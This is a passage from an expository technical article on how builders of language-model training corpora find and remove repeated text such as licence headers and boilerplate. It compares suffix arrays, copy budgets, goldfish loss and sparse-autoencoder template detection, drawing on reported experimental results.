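Some developers next apply rules to single lines to remove text that the extractor missed, such as the "3 likes" counter and the cookie notice. The rules in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* delete a line if it is a counter, contains only one word or only digits, or consists mainly of capital letters. In lines of up to ten words, they also cut stock phrases such as "sign-in" at the start or "Read more..." at the end. They delete the whole document if the affected lines contain more than 5% of its words.

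These rules remove the counter but probably miss the cookie notice, which looks like ordinary prose. They can also remove too much. On a web page that prints the MIT licence, the rule about capitals would delete the warranty disclaimer and leave the permissions above it.

C4's builders kept only lines with valid punctuation and removed repeated spans of three sentences. The wedding-design passage was probably not removed under the second rule because it contains only the end of one sentence and all of the next.

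### Suffix arrays

A suffix array finds repeated strings without deciding in advance where they begin or end. A suffix is everything from one position in a text to its end. Lee and colleagues use the word "banana" as an example. Its six suffixes, in alphabetical order, are:

| Suffix | Starts at letter |
|---|---|
| a | 6 |
| ana | 4 |
| anana | 2 |
| banana | 1 |
| na | 5 |
| nana | 3 |

The second and third suffixes both begin with "ana", so that string starts at letters 4 and 2. Sorting always groups repeated strings like this because it puts suffixes with the same beginning next to each other.

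To find repeated passages in a corpus, Lee and colleagues joined all the documents into one sequence and sorted its suffixes. Suffixes that start with "Licensed under the Apache License" are then next to each other in the list, whichever files they came from. A program only has to compare each suffix with its neighbour and record the pairs that share at least their first 50 tokens. The list takes 8 bytes per token, or 8 terabytes for a trillion tokens.

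In the example program, the copyright line, with the year and the owner's name, comes first. If it takes 10 tokens, the other 120 are the same in every file with this layout. A match of at least 50 tokens can start at any of 71 positions, and deduplication merges these matches into one. Removing it deletes the licence and leaves the copyright line. Templated text with a slot every 30 tokens is not removed at all, because no fixed stretch reaches 50 tokens.

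Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on three versions of C4. They then generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt and counted the tokens that belonged to a 50-token passage copied from the training data:

| Training data | Copied tokens after one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Without near-duplicate documents | 0.189% | 0.264% |
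| Without repeated passages | 0.138% | 0.168% |

Removing repeated passages cut copying by a factor of 14 after one epoch and 9 after two. The models trained on deduplicated data still copied some text, and they reproduced the original continuation more often when the prompt came from a duplicated document than when it came from other documents.

Removing repeated passages did not make the models worse at predicting other text. On Wikipedia, the model trained without them had a perplexity almost 3 points lower than the model trained on the original C4. In smaller models, random variation between runs was about 1 point. The experiment covered repeated text of every kind, and Lee and colleagues did not report boilerplate separately. C4 also contains little code, so the results provide little evidence about licence headers in source files.

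### Choosing how many copies to keep

Large corpora don't fit into one machine's memory, so developers divide them into parts, called shards, and search each separately. *GneissWeb* (2025) keeps the first copy in each shard and cuts later ones, while the RefinedWeb pipeline cuts every copy it finds. Under the second rule, the number of survivors depends on chance. If $C$ copies of a passage fall at random into $N$ shards, a copy survives only when none of the others is in the same shard. Wang and colleagues calculate the expected number of survivors:

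$$g_N(C) = C\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{C-1}$$

With 100 shards, an average of 1.98 copies remain of a passage that appeared twice, and 0.04 copies of one that appeared 1,000 times. Wang and colleagues considered this pattern useful because the most common repeats in their samples were mostly boilerplate. But the pattern depends on how many shards a developer uses, so they designed a method that counts copies across the whole corpus and deliberately produces a similar pattern.

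The method first cuts documents at paragraph, line and sentence boundaries and joins pieces shorter than 32 characters to the next one. It leaves blocks of code whole. In ordinary text, it again replaces numbers with a placeholder. It then hashes every piece and counts how often each hash occurs. A piece with $C$ copies and a length of $L$ characters gets a budget of

$$T(C,L) = \left\lceil 1 + \big(g_N(C)-1\big)\,\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{L}{512}\right)\right\rceil$$

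copies, where the half-brackets mean rounding up. $N$ no longer refers to real shards and is simply a setting, which the researchers fixed at 33.3. The formula gives these budgets:

| Copies in the corpus | 40 characters | 256 characters | 512 characters or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| 33 | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| 100 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Limits on repetition are looser for short pieces because people may write the same title or stock phrase independently, while long repeats are more likely to be copies.

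The method orders the copies by document number, keeps the first $T$ and marks the rest for possible deletion. If the cut-off falls inside a document, it keeps all the copies in that document. It then deletes marked pieces only where neighbouring ones total at least 100 characters, which avoids scattering small gaps through a text.

Under this last rule, short boilerplate can survive. If a 60-character copyright notice has unique text on both sides, the repeated passage is shorter than 100 characters, so every copy stays, even if there are a million. A licence header is long enough to be deleted. If the method splits a common header into lines, it allows one copy of each line, and the lines together far exceed 100 characters, so it would delete nearly every copy of the header with that layout.

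To test the method, Wang and colleagues trained 30-billion-parameter models on 295 billion tokens from differently processed versions of FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. They averaged the scores on eight benchmarks:

| Processing | Tokens left | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the published corpus | 6.28 trillion | 51.89 |
| MinHash on whole documents | 1.01 trillion | 51.51 |
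| MinHash, then one copy of each piece | 800 billion | 52.14 |
| MinHash, then suffix arrays in shards | 937 billion | 52.79 |
| MinHash, then the new method | 905 billion | 52.90 |
| The new method alone | – | 52.92 |

The new method's lead over suffix arrays is only 0.11 to 0.13 points, and the paper doesn't report how much scores vary between runs, so the two may be equally good. Its 0.76-point lead over keeping one copy is larger. Both methods use the same pieces and counts, so the result suggests that keeping some extra copies helps. However, keeping exactly one copy also means deleting isolated short pieces, and the gaps this leaves in the text could account for part of the difference.

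Short training runs may hide some effects of repetition, as in the FineWeb tests, because 295 billion tokens are less than 5% of the full corpus.

On web pages that contain code, the researchers compared their method only with no deduplication. The method removed 10.6% of the tokens and raised the average score on five benchmarks from 37.98 to 41.40. That is a large gain for a small reduction, but a simpler method might have achieved it too. The corpus consisted of web pages rather than repositories, and the paper does not report results for licence headers.

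### Licence headers in code corpora

Builders of code corpora often choose files by licence. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes looking up each repository's licence. For the 97% of repositories with no recorded licence, the developers ran a licence detector on files likely to contain one and applied the result to other files under the same path. They then excluded copyleft code. *RedPajama* (2024) describes keeping only projects under Apache, BSD or MIT licences. It also filters code by line length, mix of characters and file extension.

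This kind of selection doesn't edit the files it keeps, and it may even increase the share of files with an Apache, BSD or MIT header.

Some later developers removed the notices. *OpenCoder* (2024) reports that over 15% of code files had copyright notices at the top. Its developers considered these highly repetitive, irrelevant to coding and possibly harmful to performance, so they deleted them from the opening comments. For *Steel-LLM* (2025), a small Chinese-centred model, the developer used a ready-made step from the data-processing toolkit Data-Juicer that removes notices containing the word "copyright" from the start of code files.

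In the example program, such a rule can remove the copyright line that a suffix array would leave. It doesn't count copies, so it treats a notice that occurs once the same as one that occurs a million times. A model trained on the result could still learn the Apache licence from separate licence files, documentation and web pages, but few programs in its training data would begin with a licence header.

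### Keeping the text but not training on it

Another option, which came up in the 2023 discussion of memorisation, is to leave the header in the file and skip the loss on its tokens. If $G_i$ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{\sum_i G_i}\sum_i G_i \ln p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})$$

Skipping the loss on repeated passages leaves the text intact, but processing the skipped tokens still takes computation. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* compares this method with other treatments of repeated passages, using 1-billion-parameter models trained on 30 billion tokens. The average benchmark score was 43.5 without deduplication, 45.8 with the loss skipped on repeated passages, 47.2 with the passages cut, and 48.0 with every document that was more than 20% repeated text dropped. The main text describes the differences between these treatments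 as insignificant, but the appendix says that skipping the loss was systematically worse. One likely reason is that the skipped tokens use up part of the token budget, which leaves fewer useful tokens for training.

The goldfish loss skips scattered tokens in all training text, so it needs no search for duplicates. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, skipped about one token in four. When the model later starts to reproduce a passage, it has to guess the skipped tokens, and one wrong guess can make the rest of its output diverge from the original. The method chooses which tokens to skip by hashing the 13 tokens before each position, so identical passages always have the same gaps. If the choice were random, the model would learn the tokens skipped in one copy from other copies.

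Suppose a model assigns each learned token of a 130-token header a probability of 0.999. If it has learned them all, it reproduces the whole header with probability $0.999^{130}$, or 88%. If it never learned a quarter of the tokens but still assigns each of those a probability of 0.95, the figure falls to 17%. If it assigns them 0.8, the figure is less than 0.1%. The method therefore works best on text that is hard to predict.

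Hans and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 Wikipedia articles for 100 epochs. It memorised 84 of them with the ordinary loss and none with the goldfish loss. The goldfish loss also slowed learning, since a model had to process more text to reach the same loss on new documents. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on passages from books 128 times. On a scale where 1 is perfect recall, it scored above 0.95 on most of them with the ordinary loss and below 0.4 with the goldfish loss. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports a similar effect in continued training of models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters.

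All these tests used books or articles. Licence headers are a harder case because they come in many layouts. *Apertus* (2025) describes open models trained with a goldfish loss, which hashes the previous 50 tokens to decide whether to skip the next one. With a few exceptions, the models did not memorise test passages from books even after 128 exposures. They recalled 22 of 10,672 passages nearly word for word, all from texts such as the Bible, the US Constitution and Shakespeare's plays. The web has many versions of these texts with different line breaks. One extra token changes the hash, so the model can learn from one version the tokens that the loss skips in another.

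Headers with different comment marks would probably have the same problem. If the method skips a quarter of the tokens independently in each layout, one layout leaves about 32 of 130 tokens unlearned, but three layouts together leave only about two. A header also comes at the start of a file, where there aren't yet 50 earlier tokens to hash. Hans and colleagues recommend standardising the text before hashing, which for code could include removing comment marks and line breaks.

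### Finding templates with sparse autoencoders

Hashes and suffix arrays find repeated wording, but they miss templates that express the same thing in different words. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that could find some such templates. A language model reads each document, and a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 latents processes the model's activations. The method records each latent's highest activation in the document, which gives a list of the concepts present. The document doesn't have to come from the model's training data.

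Jiang and colleagues then look for pairs of latents that occur together unexpectedly often. If latents $i$ and $j$ are active in shares $p_i$ and $p_j$ of the documents, and both are active in a share $p_{ij}$, their score is

$$\mathrm{NPMI} = \frac{\ln\big(p_{ij}/(p_i\,p_j)\big)}{-\ln p_{ij}}$$

The score is 0 for unrelated latents and 1 for latents that always occur together. Suppose a latent for cookies and one for newsletters are each active on 3% of pages, and both are active on 2%. If they were unrelated, both would be active on 0.09% of pages. Their score is 0.79, and they may occur together because of a common page template. The researchers ignore pairs of latents with similar labels, such as "dog" and "pet", because those pairs are obvious.

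In a sample of 5,000 documents from The Pile, latents for questions and answers occurred together with latents for software in Stack Exchange discussions, and latents for biography occurred with latents for categories in Wikipedia articles that list categories. The researchers also examined the data used to fine-tune Tulu-3, an open model, and found that a special format for maths problems made the model add "I hope it is correct" to its answers.

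The method is better suited to exploring a sample than to cleaning a corpus. Jiang and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model as the reader, which would be very expensive to run on trillions of tokens. A developer could use the latents to find a template, then write a rule that removes it with little compute.

### What removal can damage

Cutting an exact match can break a text in the middle of a sentence. One repeated passage in RefinedWeb seems to be a quotation from Google's guidelines, which the surrounding article introduces with a colon, so cutting the quotation leaves the colon with nothing to introduce. *Galactica* (2022) describes limiting such damage by shrinking each cut to the nearest paragraph boundaries, and Wang and colleagues' 100-character rule has a similar purpose. Dropping the whole document avoids broken text but loses everything else in it. The RefinedWeb developers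 cut passages, although dropping documents scored slightly higher, because dropping documents would have left them with too little data.

Removal can also separate a text from its source. Lee and colleagues point out that attributions often repeat across documents, so deduplication may remove only the attribution and leave the content. Removing the header from a code file deletes the copyright notice, which names the owner, and the conditions for reusing the program. The program stays in the corpus, and a model may learn to reproduce it without either.

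Programmers need the exact wording of licence headers, since a paraphrased licence is a different legal text. Lee and colleagues counted all copied output as a problem in their measurements, but noted that whether memorisation is desirable depends on the text and the model's purpose.

### No removal, full removal or a cap

A cap is a compromise that keeps at most $k$ copies of each passage. Suppose a code corpus has 10 million files of 1,000 tokens each, and one million of them begin with the same 130-token Apache header:

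| Policy | Headers left | Header tokens | Files with the header |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 1,000,000 | 130 million | 10% |
| Cap of 1,000 copies | 1,000 | 130,000 | 0.01% |
| Removal of all copies | 0 | 0 | None |

Removing every header frees 130 million tokens, enough for about 149,000 more programs of 870 tokens each. A cap of 1,000 still frees 99.9% of those tokens.

The number of copies a model needs is less clear. In the tests on The Pile, models could recite some passages that appeared only 100 times, and more copies helped. A cap of 1,000 might therefore be enough for a large model to complete the header when a programmer begins it, but no experiment has established the number needed for licences. Wang and colleagues' formula sets a cap of one for long passages, which is probably too low.

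The cap also changes how often the model would write the licence header unprompted. Without removal, one training file in ten begins with the header, and a model would begin new files with it at the same rate. With the cap, the share is one in 10,000. The model might still be able to reproduce the licence, but it would hardly ever add it unless asked.

The result also depends on which headers count as the same passage. If the million headers came in 20 common layouts and the developer treated each layout as a different passage, a cap of 1,000 would leave 20,000 headers. Removing comment marks and line breaks before counting would bring this back to 1,000. If the developer kept a random 1,000 copies instead of the first 1,000, layouts that were common before the cap would still be common after it.

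A cap could also harm a model if a developer applies it to a very large number of passages. A cap of 150 copies would leave every passage that exceeded it close to the repeat count that did most harm to the 344-million-parameter model in Chudnovsky and colleagues' experiments. A few capped licences contain too little text to matter, but millions of capped web notices might contain enough.

In these training experiments, none of the researchers examined the models' features. Lee and colleagues measured perplexity and copied output, while Wang and colleagues and the RefinedWeb developers relied mainly on benchmark scores. To find out how removal affects features, someone could train three models on the corpora in the table and look for licence latents in each. The dictionaries for all three models would need to be trained on the same text, with headers included, because that text also affects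 which latents appear.
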